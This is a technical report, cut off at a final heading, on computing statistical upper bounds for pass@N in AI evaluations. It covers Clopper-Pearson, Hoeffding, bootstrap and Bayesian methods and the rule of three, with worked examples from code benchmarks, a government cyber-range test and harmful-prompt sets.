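# Upper bounds on pass@N: what a sample of attempts supports, and what depends on task difficulty

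## What pass@N measures and what an upper bound on it promises

Pass@N is the probability that at least one of N attempts at a task succeeds. Researchers use it for systems whose output varies from run to run, mainly language models and the agents built on them. The measure comes from program synthesis, where Kulal and colleagues used it in 2019 for translating pseudocode into code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) adopted it for Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. Most papers write pass@k. This report writes pass@N, where N is the number of attempts in a claim, and uses n for the number of attempts an evaluator actually ran.

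A task is one problem in an evaluation, such as a function to write or a network to break into. An attempt is one run of the model on a task, and every attempt at a task starts from the same point. A checker, which may be a test suite, a grading model or a person, marks each attempt as a success or a failure. A task's per-attempt success rate, p, is the probability that a single attempt succeeds.

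This p describes the whole setup, including the model. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, call it "operational" because a different prompt, token limit or scorer yields a different p. The best setup can also depend on N. For one small Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that a sampling temperature (which controls how much the outputs vary) of 0.2 gave the highest pass@1, while 0.8 gave the highest pass@100. A bound computed from runs at 0.2 therefore doesn't apply to a user who samples a hundred times at 0.8.

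### One attempt and many

If attempts at a task are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 - p)^N. For a single task, then,

pass@N = 1 - (1 - p)^N.

Attempts are independent if, once the task and its p are fixed, the outcome of one does not help predict the outcome of the next. Singh and Singh describe this as the usual assumption of evaluations that count successes. It fails if the attempts are not separate runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticizes the practice of using the number of test cases for one submission as n, although ten tests of one program are one attempt. Dependent attempts and faulty checkers also occur in practice and can make a bound wrong, but the arithmetic below assumes independence and a correct checker.

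Pass@N rises quickly with N. Chen and colleagues show three tasks from HumanEval, their benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems, on which a single Codex sample passes with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With ten attempts, the chance that at least one passes rises from 0.17 to 0.84 on the second task, and with a hundred it rises from 0.005 to 0.39 on the third. Across all of HumanEval, Codex solved 28.8% of the tasks with one sample per task and 70.2% with a hundred.

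A low success rate on single attempts is poor evidence that a capability is absent. Suppose a model fails at some harmful task 99 times in 100. A user who can tell success from failure, and who loses little by failing, can keep trying. At least one of 100 attempts succeeds with probability 0.63, and at least one of 300 with probability 0.95. A claim that such a user will not get the result therefore has to be about pass@N, where N is the number of attempts the user could make.

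Some engineers distrust pass@N because it requires only one success in N attempts. In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, Marc Brooker points out that a twenty-sided die rolls a given number 5% of the time and so has a pass@100 of 99.4%, which doesn't make it a good product. He argues that people who work with an agent that succeeds once in ten tries call it junk, and he would reserve the measure for simple tasks with reliable evaluators and no human in the loop. This seems right about product quality, but it is a much weaker objection to using pass@N to support a claim that a model lacks a capability, because the concern there is someone who needs only one success. His point about conditions still applies, since N attempts are worth less than the formula implies if failures use up a lot of time or resources, or if successes are hard to recognize.

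### Pass@N is not best-of-N

Pass@N counts a task as solved if any of the N outputs is correct, but someone still has to find the correct one. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that already knows the unit tests pick the best of k samples, and they also measured selection without the oracle. Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training on standalone functions, solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one sample per task and 77.5% when the unit tests were used to choose among 100 samples. Choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability instead gave 44.5%, about a sixth of the gain.

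Newer work on quite different tasks finds a similar gap. In *ScaleDiag* (2026), four models had to locate the right point on a screen. Having an oracle pick from eight samples raised accuracy by 5.1 to 11.0 percentage points over a single deterministic answer, whereas automatically choosing the most central of the eight points changed it by -1.4 to +0.3 points. The correct point often appeared only once or twice in the eight samples, so a rule that favours the biggest cluster missed it. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, give the general reason. A vote among samples converges on the model's most common answer, so if that answer is wrong, further samples make it more likely to win. They add that code has test suites, formal proofs have proof assistants and numerical problems have answer keys, but most deployments have no comparably sound checker.

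*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls the difference between pass@N and the success rate after selection the generation-verification gap, and notes that the gap closes only with a perfect verifier. Since selection can never beat pass@N, an upper bound on pass@N is also an upper bound on the success rate of a user who has N samples but no checker. A lower bound on pass@N does not give a lower bound for that user, so showing that pass@100 is at least 60% leaves open how often the user would get a correct answer.

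### Confidence bounds from a count

The evaluator never observes p, only c successes in n attempts. A 95% upper confidence bound is a number U computed from c and n by a fixed rule. If the whole evaluation were repeated many times, U would be at or above the true value in at least 95% of the repetitions, whatever that value is. A 95% lower bound L would be at or below the true value in at least 95% of them.

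A claim that a model cannot do a task, or can do it at most 1% of the time, requires only an upper bound, because the only dangerous error is understating the true rate. A one-sided 95% bound assigns the entire 5% error allowance to that mistake. The more familiar two-sided 95% interval splits the allowance, with 2.5% at each end, so its upper limit is higher than the claim requires.

For a single task the standard rule is the one that the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Statisticians call it exact because it works from the binomial distribution itself and needs no bell-curve approximation. U is the success rate at which c or fewer successes in n attempts would turn up only 5% of the time, that is, the solution of

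sum over i from 0 to c of C(n, i) U^i (1 - U)^(n - i) = 0.05,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i attempts out of n. L is the rate at which c or more successes would turn up only 5% of the time. Statistics packages return both directly: U is the 95% quantile of a beta distribution with parameters c + 1 and n - c, and L is the 5% quantile with parameters c and n - c + 1. (If every attempt succeeds, U is 1. If every attempt fails, L is 0.)

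Because the number of successes is a whole number, the bound usually holds more often than its nominal rate. With ten attempts and a true p of 0.3, U falls below 0.3 only when all ten attempts fail, which happens 2.8% of the time. The nominal 95% bound therefore holds 97.2% of the time.

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, in 3 of 10 attempts. With c = 3 and n = 10, the one-sided 95% limits on p are L = 0.087 and U = 0.607, so the result is consistent with a model that completes the attack about one time in eleven and with one that completes it about three times in five. The two-sided 95% interval is wider, from 0.067 to 0.652.

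These limits apply only to the setup AISI tested. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected a larger budget to improve results. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alerts, so a failed attempt had no consequences, whereas a real intruder may not get ten tries. The limits also don't apply to later versions of the model. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint had completed the same range in 6 of 10 attempts, which gives one-sided limits of 0.30 and 0.85. The plausible success rates for the two checkpoints overlap, so the counts alone are not enough to establish that the newer one was better at this task.

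The 95% in a confidence bound describes how often the procedure gives a bound that holds over many evaluations, not the probability that p is below 0.607. A Bayesian credible bound does give a probability for p itself, but it requires a prior distribution, a statement of which values of p were plausible before the attempts. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the 95% credible upper bound is 0.56 under either a uniform prior or the Jeffreys prior, a common default that puts more weight near 0 and 1. A more sceptical prior, equivalent to one earlier success and nine earlier failures, lowers the bound to 0.36. Singh and Singh use both kinds of interval, Clopper-Pearson for the share of tasks with no successes and Jeffreys posteriors for the success rates of individual tasks. Either kind can be sensible, but for a claim of absence that has to convince people with different priors, the confidence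 bound has the advantage that its guarantee does not depend on a prior.

### One task, any N

For one task, a bound on p is already a bound on pass@N. The function 1 - (1 - p)^N rises with p, so p lies at or below U exactly when pass@N lies at or below 1 - (1 - U)^N. The same 95% therefore covers every N at once, including values of N far larger than the n attempts in the sample. For the 3-of-10 result:

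| N | pass@N at L = 0.087 | pass@N at p = 0.3 | pass@N at U = 0.607 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.9999 |
| 30 | 0.94 | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 |

The L column is the informative one here. With 95% confidence, ten attempts at this range would have succeeded at least once with probability 0.60 or more, which solidly demonstrates that the capability was present under the test's conditions. The upper limit on pass@10 rules out almost nothing. A single success in a small sample usually makes upper bounds at large N uninformative, because the exponent magnifies the remaining uncertainty about p. To cap pass@100 at 10%, an evaluator needs U to be at most 0.00105, a success rate of roughly one in 950 attempts.

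### Averaging over tasks

A benchmark contains many tasks, each with its own p. Its pass@N is the average of 1 - (1 - p)^N over those tasks, so a bound on p no longer converts as directly into a bound on pass@N.

Two benchmarks with the same mean success rate can have very different pass@N. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on 20% of the tasks in a mixed benchmark and never on the rest, while on a uniform benchmark it succeeds on every task with probability 0.1. The mean success rate is 10% on both. At N = 100, the model solves essentially all of the solvable tasks in the mixed benchmark, so pass@100 is 20%, compared with 99.997% on the uniform benchmark. The two benchmarks can't be distinguished from one attempt per task on randomly drawn tasks, because each attempt has a 10% chance of success on either. A second attempt per task provides some evidence of the difference, since both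 attempts succeed on an average of 5% of tasks in the mixed benchmark and 1% in the uniform one.

Putting the mean success rate s into the single-task formula is therefore a poor way to estimate pass@N, but it gives an upper bound. Bay and Yearick prove that the true average is at most 1 - (1 - s)^N, with equality only when all tasks are equally hard. For the mixed benchmark, this bound is valid but nearly useless, because it is 99.997% and the true average is 20%.

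Rankings can also flip as N grows. An appendix to *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) compares three tasks with success rates of 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9 against three with rates of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. The first set has a pass@1 of 53% and the second 13%, but at N = 100 the first reaches 70% and the second 99.8%. For the same reason, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, tracks the curve from pass@1 to pass@256.

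Measurements on real agents show the same pattern. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) compared a model before and after reinforcement fine-tuning on five business scenarios of about a hundred tasks each. Fine-tuning raised the mean success rate (pass@1) in every scenario, by between 4 and 15 percentage points. The overall difference was no longer statistically significant at pass@5 and had almost disappeared at pass@20. They interpret this to mean that training mostly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve.

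### The fixed benchmark and the task population

A bound on a benchmark's pass@N can have either of two targets. One is the average over the benchmark's own m tasks, where only the attempts are random. The other is the average over the wider population of tasks from which these m came, where the choice of tasks is random too. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction for ordinary accuracy, between "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, some pairs of models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not across the task population.

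Milletarì and Kundu measured the gap in a simulation of 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each. The standard error of the mean success rate was about 0.020 when only the attempts varied and about 0.073 when the choice of tasks varied too. More attempts shrink the 0.020 towards zero but have little effect on the rest of the error, which only more tasks can reduce. Relying on more tasks assumes that they resemble random draws from the population, but benchmark authors often select tasks deliberately.

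AISI's ten attempts bound p for a single range, "The Last Ones". As evidence about corporate networks in general, they are a sample of one task. In the same April evaluation, the model failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower". A hundred more attempts at "The Last Ones" would have narrowed the 0.09 to 0.61 interval for p, but the sample would still have contained only one task.

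## Bounding pass@N from at least N attempts per task

If an evaluator ran at least N attempts at every task, the sample shows directly how often N attempts include a success, so a bound on pass@N needs no assumption about how difficulty varies between tasks. Singh and Singh likewise state that, with n attempts per task, the usual estimate depends only on the design of the evaluation for N up to n and becomes an extrapolation for larger N.

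In a hypothetical evaluation, a model makes 10 attempts at each of 100 tasks. It solves 12 tasks at least once and fails every attempt at the other 88. How high could its pass@10 be?

### An unbiased estimate

The simplest way to measure pass@N is to run N attempts per task and count the tasks with at least one success, as Kulal and colleagues did. Chen and colleagues point out that this figure can vary a lot between evaluations. They ran 200 attempts per task to estimate pass@N for N up to 100, and introduced an estimator that uses all 200.

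The extra attempts help because any N of the n attempts are a fair sample of N attempts. There are C(n, N) ways to choose N attempts out of n, and if c attempts succeeded, C(n - c, N) of these subsets contain only failures. The share of subsets with at least one success is therefore

1 - C(n - c, N) / C(n, N),

and this is the estimate of the task's pass@N. If fewer than N attempts failed, every subset contains a success and the estimate is 1.

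The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated evaluations equals the true pass@N. Any one subset of N attempts, chosen before the outcomes are known, contains a success with probability exactly 1 - (1 - p)^N. The estimator is the fraction of all such subsets that contain a success. Averaging over the subsets leaves the expected value unchanged, even though they overlap. Chen and colleagues prove this algebraically by summing over the binomial distribution of c.

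Ten attempts have 252 subsets of size N = 5. If one attempt succeeded, half of the subsets omit it, so the estimate is 0.5. If three succeeded, only 21 subsets omit all three, so the estimate is 0.917. At N = 10 there is only one subset, so the estimate is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. In the running example, this gives an estimated pass@10 of 12%. The estimated pass@5 ranges from 6% if each of the 12 solved tasks had one success to 12% if each had six or more.

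The binomial coefficients become very large when n is large, so Chen and colleagues compute the estimate as 1 minus the product of (1 - N/i) over i from n - c + 1 to n.

For a benchmark, the evaluator applies the formula to each task and then averages the results. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) describes this order in its account of its error bars. If the 12 solved tasks had five successes each, pooling all 1,000 attempts before applying the formula would give a pass@10 of 46% instead of 12%.

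### Why plugging in the success rate gives too low a figure

Putting the observed success rate c/n into 1 - (1 - p)^N underestimates pass@N on average. For example, suppose p is 0.5 and n and N are both 2, so the true pass@2 is 0.75. Two attempts produce zero, one or two successes with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. For these outcomes the formula gives 0, 0.75 and 1, with an expected value of 0.625. The unbiased estimator gives 0, 1 and 1, with an expected value of 0.75.

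The cause is the curvature of (1 - p)^N. When c/n is too low, the estimated chance of failing every time rises by more than it falls when c/n is too high by the same amount, so noise in c/n lowers the estimated pass@N on average. Chen and colleagues describe the shortcut as drawing N attempts with replacement from the n that the evaluator ran. Some draws then repeat an attempt, and repeating a failed attempt adds no new chance to succeed. They found that the shortcut consistently underestimates pass@N and that the gap doesn't fully close even when n is more than five times N. A model can also seem better just because someone ran more attempts.

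The error is larger in the conditions that matter for an absence claim. With p = 0.1 and ten attempts, the true pass@10 is 0.651, but the shortcut averages 0.494, so an upper bound built on it starts about 16 points too low.

### Noise on a single task

The variance of the unbiased estimator for one task has an exact formula, which Milletarì and Kundu derive and *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a paper on a benchmark of business tasks, also gives. Writing h(c) for the estimate after c successes, the variance is

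sum over c from 0 to n of h(c)^2 C(n, c) p^c (1 - p)^(n - c), minus (1 - (1 - p)^N)^2.

This is the average of the squared estimate minus the square of its average, and its square root is the standard error. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Pass@k*, criticize pass@k partly on the grounds that its variance has no closed form and so requires computation-heavy approximations such as the bootstrap. That is wrong for a single task, at least once p is given, because this formula is a closed form.

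Running more than N attempts per task reduces the noise considerably. With p = 0.1 and N = 10, the standard error on one task is 0.48 for ten attempts and 0.29 for twenty. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a study of diffusion language models, calculates the largest possible standard error for any p and recommends 2N to 4N attempts per task. On MBPP, which has 974 short programming problems, its worst-case 95% margins are ±1.4 and ±2.0 percentage points, depending on the setting. With only N attempts per task, the worst case on 974 tasks would be ±3.1 points. These margins cover only the noise from attempts, with the tasks held fixed.

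The formula contains the unknown p, and evaluators usually substitute c/n for it. This is misleading if every attempt failed, because c/n is then 0, and so are the estimate and its standard error, as if the result were certain. Milletarì and Kundu warn that a run of failures doesn't establish that p is zero. A task with p = 0.05 has a true pass@10 of 0.40, yet ten attempts at it all fail 60% of the time, so most ten-attempt evaluations would report 0 ± 0 for it.

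In the running example, 88 of the 100 tasks are in this position. Adding up the substituted variances gives a standard error of at most 1.7 percentage points for the benchmark's pass@10, all of it from the 12 solved tasks. If the model succeeded on those tasks every time, the calculated standard error would be zero. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* argues that its margins are pessimistic in practice because p is often exactly 0 on hard problems. That may be true, but ten failures aren't enough to distinguish a p of 0 from a p of 0.05, so an upper bound can't rely on it.

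### Noise between tasks

So far the tasks have been fixed. If they are instead m random draws from a wider population, the variance of the estimated pass@N is

(variance of the true pass@N between tasks + average variance within a task) / m.

Only the second term in the brackets shrinks with more attempts per task.

Treating attempts on the same task as independent can make an error bar far too small. In Milletarì and Kundu's simulation of 20 tasks, the standard error fell from 0.073 to 0.025 when they treated all 400 attempts as independent. With the observed mean success rate of 0.4825, this lowers the one-sided 95% upper bound from 0.603 to 0.524.

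The true population mean in this simulation is 0.5, so both bounds hold for that draw. But over many repetitions, the pooled bound would fall below 0.5 about 27% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Extra attempts per task make this worse, because the pooled standard error keeps shrinking towards zero while the uncertainty from having only 20 tasks remains.

The correct calculation is to compute the unbiased estimate for each task, take the sample variance of these m estimates, and divide by m. The spread of the estimates already includes both sources of noise, so they need no separate treatment. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* uses this procedure for its error bars.

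When N equals n, each task contributes a 0 or a 1. The variance of the average is then q(1 - q)/m, where q is the true pass@n, regardless of how much of that variance is between tasks and how much is within them. For the running example, this gives a standard error of about 3.2 points, roughly twice the largest value from the within-task formula.

### Eight bounds from the same data

The standard error is only a step towards a bound, and there are several ways to take the next one. For 12 solved tasks out of 100, one-sided 95% upper bounds on pass@10 range from 17% to 58%:

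| Method | Bound on pass@10 | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 17.3% | independent tasks, and enough solved tasks for a bell curve |
| Bootstrap over tasks | 17% or 18% | the same, with the sample standing in for the population |
| Wilson | 18.4% | independent tasks, and a better approximation |
| Uniform prior on the share of tasks solved | 18.5% | independent tasks and the prior |
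| Clopper-Pearson | 18.7% | independent tasks |
| Hoeffding, sharper form | 21.4% | independent tasks |
| Hoeffding, simple form | 24.2% | independent tasks |
| Uniform prior on every task's success rate | 55% to 58% | independent attempts and 100 separate priors |

### The exact bound on the number of solved tasks

If tasks are drawn at random, each one has the same probability of being solved within ten attempts, and that probability is pass@10. The number of solved tasks therefore follows a binomial distribution, and the Clopper-Pearson rule applies with tasks in place of attempts. If 12 of 100 tasks are solved, the upper bound on pass@10 is 18.7%.

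This bound avoids the problem with unsolved tasks because it never assigns them a success rate. It allows for the possibility that some of the 88 went unsolved by chance, since if the true pass@10 were 18.7%, 12 or fewer tasks would be solved 5% of the time. The ten attempts at a task need not be independent of one another, provided that the claim concerns ten attempts run in the same way, but the bound assumes that the tasks are independent. If the benchmark contained ten problems with ten near-identical variants of each, the evidence would be closer to that from ten tasks than from 100, and the bound would be too low.

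The rule also works when the target is the average over these particular 100 tasks. Each task then has its own probability of being solved, so the count is no longer exactly binomial. Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1956 that such a count is at least as concentrated around its mean as a binomial count with the same mean. This means a result as low as 12 is no more likely than in the binomial calculation, so the 18.7% upper bound remains valid and is usually higher than necessary.

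Pass@N rises with N, so an upper bound on pass@10 is also an upper bound on pass@9, pass@5 and pass@1. The single bound of 18.7% therefore holds for all of them at the same 95% confidence level.

### Normal approximations and the bootstrap

The most common upper limit is the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, according to which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. In the running example it gives 17.3%, 1.4 points below the exact bound.

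Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested how well such intervals work on small evaluations. They simulated models with known success rates, generated results for 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Normal intervals with a nominal level of 95% contained it only 92.5% of the time at 100 questions. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of their nominal level. When a model got every question wrong, or every question right, the normal interval had zero width. On a real tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, some normal intervals extended beyond 0 or 1 and others had zero width.

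The 92.5% averages over success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, but a claim that a capability is absent concerns rates near 0, where the normal approximation is least accurate. Suppose the true pass@10 is 3% and the evaluation has 100 tasks. The model solves either no tasks or one task in 19.5% of evaluations. The normal upper bound is then 0 or 2.6%, both below 3%, so a nominal 95% bound holds only 80.5% of the time. The Clopper-Pearson bound fails only when the model solves no tasks, so it holds 95.2% of the time.

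Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper-Pearson too conservative and recommend Wilson intervals (a normal approximation that computes the standard error at the limit, so the interval doesn't shrink to zero width when there are no successes) or Bayesian ones, which is reasonable for an interval that describes a score. For an upper bound that supports a safety claim, Clopper-Pearson seems the better choice because it guarantees its confidence level at every true value, and its bound here is only 0.3 points higher than Wilson's.

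The bootstrap uses resampling instead of a bell curve. To bound pass@N, the evaluator draws m tasks at random, with replacement, from the m in the sample and recomputes the benchmark's estimate. The upper bound is the 95th percentile of the estimates from thousands of repetitions. Each drawn task must include all its attempts. *One Success Isn't Reliability* does this for pass@1, keeping each task's 20 outcomes together and adding no separate within-task variance. In the running example, the 95th percentile lies almost exactly on the boundary between 17 and 18 solved tasks, so the bound is 17% or 18% depending on the random draws.

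Resampling the attempts within each task as well would bias pass@10 downward. Because the draws are with replacement, a task with one success in ten keeps that success in only 65% of resamples. If the 12 solved tasks had one success each, the resampled pass@10 would average 7.8%, although the estimate is 12%. The plug-in shortcut has the same bias. Resampling only whole tasks avoids it, but still can't produce successes that the sample doesn't contain. If the model had solved no tasks, every resample would have a pass@10 of zero, and the bound would be zero too.

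### Hoeffding's inequality and values of N below n

In 1963 Hoeffding published an inequality for averages of independent quantities that lie between 0 and 1. The unbiased estimates for the m tasks are such quantities. With 95% confidence, the true pass@N is at most

estimate + square root of (ln(20) / (2m)).

For 100 tasks the added margin is 12.2 points, so the bound in the running example is 24.2%. The margin is the same whether the estimate is 2% or 50%, because the formula doesn't use the variance. Reducing it to 5 points would take 600 tasks. A sharper form of the inequality, from the same paper, uses the estimate and gives 21.4%. Both forms hold for any number of tasks and any spread of difficulty, and for a fixed benchmark as well as a population. A small sample therefore doesn't invalidate them, as it can the normal approximation.

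When N equals n, the exact bound is lower than the one from Hoeffding's inequality and has the same guarantee. Hoeffding's inequality is useful when N is smaller than n, because the estimates for individual tasks can then be fractions and the binomial distribution no longer describes their sum. Suppose each of the 12 solved tasks in the running example has a single success. Each contributes 0.5 to the pass@5 estimate, which is then 6%. The simple form of the inequality gives an upper bound of 18.2%, only slightly lower than the 18.7% bound on pass@10, which also applies to pass@5. The sharper form gives 13.6%.

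Another option is to keep only the first five attempts at each task, discard the rest, and apply the exact bound to the number of tasks solved in those five. If six of the 12 successes fell within the first five attempts, the bound on pass@5 is 11.5%. But the bound then depends on where the successes happened to fall. The evaluator also has to choose the attempts before seeing any results, since picking the five with the fewest successes gives a bound that doesn't hold at its stated rate.

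### Bayesian intervals

Hariri and colleagues start from a prior on each task's success rate, uniform by default, and update it with the observed outcomes. Simple formulas then give the mean and standard deviation of the resulting distribution for the whole benchmark. With many tasks, this distribution is close to normal.

They estimate the mean success rate, not pass@N, to rank models. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, the ranking of 11 models by the Bayesian score settled after an average of about 44 and 27 attempts per question, while rankings by pass@N needed about 70 and 49. With a uniform prior, the Bayesian ranking is always the same as the ranking by plain average accuracy, so most of this advantage comes from ranking by the mean instead of pass@N. This is a good argument for ranking models by their average, but it has little bearing on a user who can try ten times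 and needs one success, since the order of two models at pass@1 can reverse at larger N.

The prior also strongly affects the level of the score, which matters for a bound but not for a ranking. If each of the 12 solved tasks in the running example had one success, the model succeeded in 1.2% of its attempts. The Bayesian estimate of its mean success rate would be 9.3%, because each of the 88 unsolved tasks counts as having a success rate of one in twelve.

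The effect is larger at pass@10. The paper's software library, scorio, includes a function that applies the same priors to pass@N. It assigns an expected pass@10 of 0.48 to a task with no successes in ten attempts. In the running example, where the model solved 12% of the tasks, the estimated pass@10 is between 51% and 54%, depending on how many successes the solved tasks had. The one-sided 95% upper limit is between 55% and 58%.

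Independent uniform priors on 100 tasks amount to a strong assumption about the benchmark, even though a uniform prior on one task looks noncommittal. Before any attempt, they imply that the benchmark's average pass@10 is 91%, with a standard deviation of only 2 points. They also imply that about nine of the 100 tasks will have no successes in ten attempts, but the actual number was 88. The data contradict the prior, but the method can't correct for this because it updates each task separately, without using results from the others.

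In this example the bound is safe but uninformative, while in other cases the same method gives a bound that is too low. If every task had a success rate of 0.2, the true pass@10 would be 89%. The prior would make unlucky tasks seem harder than they are, and the upper limit would average about 85%. With 100 tasks, the limit would fall below the true value in nearly every evaluation.

A single prior on the benchmark's pass@10 avoids the problem. With a uniform prior on the share of tasks that the model solves in ten attempts, 12 out of 100 gives an upper limit of 18.5%, close to the exact bound. A more ambitious remedy is to estimate from the data how success rates vary across tasks. Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions in groups of varying difficulty, and repeated attempts at a set of tasks have the same structure. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups had the right coverage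 at every sample size. The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals, which treated the questions as independent, did not. However, the Bayesian method assumes that difficulty follows a particular family of distributions, and the simulated data came from that family.

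## Bounding pass@N when every attempt failed

Claims that a model lacks a capability usually rest on evaluations in which every attempt failed. The estimated pass@N is then zero, and so are the normal and bootstrap upper limits, whether the model failed three times or three thousand. The Clopper-Pearson bound does depend on the number of failures, and with no successes it reduces to a one-line formula that also works when N is larger than n, the number of attempts sampled.

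### One task and the rule of three

A model with success rate p fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 - p)^n. The 95% upper bound U is the success rate at which this probability is 5%, so

(1 - U)^n = 0.05, and therefore U = 1 - 0.05^(1/n).

For large n, U is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is 2.996. After 100 failures, the exact bound is 2.95% and the approximation is 3%. After ten failures, they are 25.9% and 30%, so the approximation is conservative.

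Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularized it in 1983 with medical examples such as a surgeon's still-perfect record. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites similar work in emergency medicine and reliability engineering, where zero failures are also common.

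Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, show that the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit is the only popular non-Bayesian method that gives the rule of three. The Wilson limit, for instance, is 2.63% after 100 failures. A model with p = 2.8% has a 5.8% chance of failing 100 times in a row, so at that success rate the nominal 95% Wilson bound holds only 94.2% of the time.

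Substituting U into the single-task formula gives

pass@N ≤ 1 - 0.05^(N/n),

which depends only on the ratio of N to n. After 100 failures, pass@10 is at most 25.9%, pass@100 is at most 95%, and the limit on pass@1000 is indistinguishable from 100%.

The upper bound on pass@100 is as high as 95% because the evaluator has seen only one run of 100 attempts. If 95% of such runs contained a success, 5% would still contain none, and at 95% confidence the evaluator can't rule out that this was one of them.

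A few failed attempts therefore support only a loose upper bound. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs AI benchmarks, tests each model four times on every problem in its collection of open mathematical problems (*About FrontierMath*, 2026). Four failures on one problem give an upper bound of 52.7% on the model's success rate for that problem.

### How many failures a bound requires

Solving the formula for n gives the number of consecutive failures needed to bring pass@N down to a chosen limit b:

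n ≥ N × ln(0.05) / ln(1 - b).

For small b this is about 3N/b.

| Upper bound on pass@N | Failures needed | For N = 10 | For N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3N | 44 | 433 |
| 10% | 28.4N | 285 | 2,844 |
| 1% | 298N | 2,981 | 29,808 |

A 90% confidence level requires 23% fewer attempts than a 95% level, and a 99% level requires 54% more. Methods that estimate very small success rates indirectly can require fewer attempts, but they need further assumptions.

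An evaluator can also fix n and calculate how often a model with a given success rate would fail every time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) does this for public sets of harmful prompts, counting a harmful answer as a "success". A model that answers harmfully once in a thousand prompts would give no harmful answers 73.1% of the time on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, and 59.4% of the time on AdvBench, which has 520. Lowering that chance to 5% takes just under 3,000 prompts, but the largest set in the comparison has 2,100.

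### Many tasks without a success

Suppose a model fails all n attempts at each of m tasks. If its success rates on the tasks are p_1 to p_m, the probability of this result is the product of all the (1 - p_i)^n. At 95% confidence, the evaluator can exclude any success rates that make this probability less than 5%, so the product of the (1 - p_i) is at least 0.05^(1/n).

The average chance of failing N times is the arithmetic mean of the (1 - p_i)^N. An arithmetic mean is never smaller than the corresponding geometric mean, which here is at least 0.05^(N/(mn)). It follows that

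average pass@N ≤ 1 - 0.05^(N/(mn)).

For a fixed benchmark, mn failures spread over m tasks thus bound the average pass@N exactly as tightly as mn failures on a single task bound that task's pass@N. With 100 tasks and ten attempts at each, the upper bounds are 3.0% for pass@10, 25.9% for pass@100 and 95% for pass@1000.

The arithmetic and geometric means are equal only when all tasks are equally hard, so equal difficulty is the worst case. The table shows three benchmarks of 100 tasks. On each, a model would fail all 1,000 attempts exactly 5% of the time.

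| Tasks the model can solve | p on each of those tasks | Average pass@10 | Average pass@100 | Average pass@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 100 | 0.30% | 3.0% | 25.9% | 95.0% |
| 10 | 2.95% | 2.6% | 9.5% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 25.9% | 0.95% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

If the chance of success is concentrated in one task, the model soon solves that task and further attempts add nothing, whereas if it is spread thinly over 100 tasks, almost every additional attempt is at a task the model has yet to solve. The same reasoning gives an upper bound at large N when some attempts succeeded.

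If the evaluator drew the tasks at random from a wider population and wants a limit for that population, the formula still holds when N is at least n. For smaller N, the limit stays at 1 - 0.05^(1/m), which is 2.95% for 100 tasks, because the model might solve 2.95% of the tasks in the population every time, and a random sample of 100 tasks would miss all of them 5% of the time. The limit on pass@1 is therefore 0.3% for these 100 tasks but 2.95% for the population, and more attempts per task can't reduce the population limit.

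Singh and Singh give a general certificate for randomly drawn tasks that includes this case. It is two-sided, so it uses 0.025 instead of 0.05, which raises the limit on pass@100 in the example from 25.9% to 30.8%. The one-sided version is enough for a claim of absence.

Bounding each task separately and averaging the results gives a bound that is far too high. Ten failures bound each task's pass@10 at 95%, so the average of the 100 bounds is also 95%, although the right figure is 3.0%. Averaging assumes that the model was very unlucky on all 100 tasks at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* similarly warns that combining several rule-of-three figures for medical risks compounds their pessimism.

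Sets of harmful prompts usually fit the formula with n = 1, since each prompt is a separate task. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives an upper bound of 0.57% when 520 prompts produce no harmful answers, and 0.14% when 2,100 produce none. These are bounds on pass@1. If a user could send each prompt 100 times, the upper bounds on the average share of prompts that yield at least one harmful answer would be 43.8% and 13.3%.

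### The average task and the easiest task

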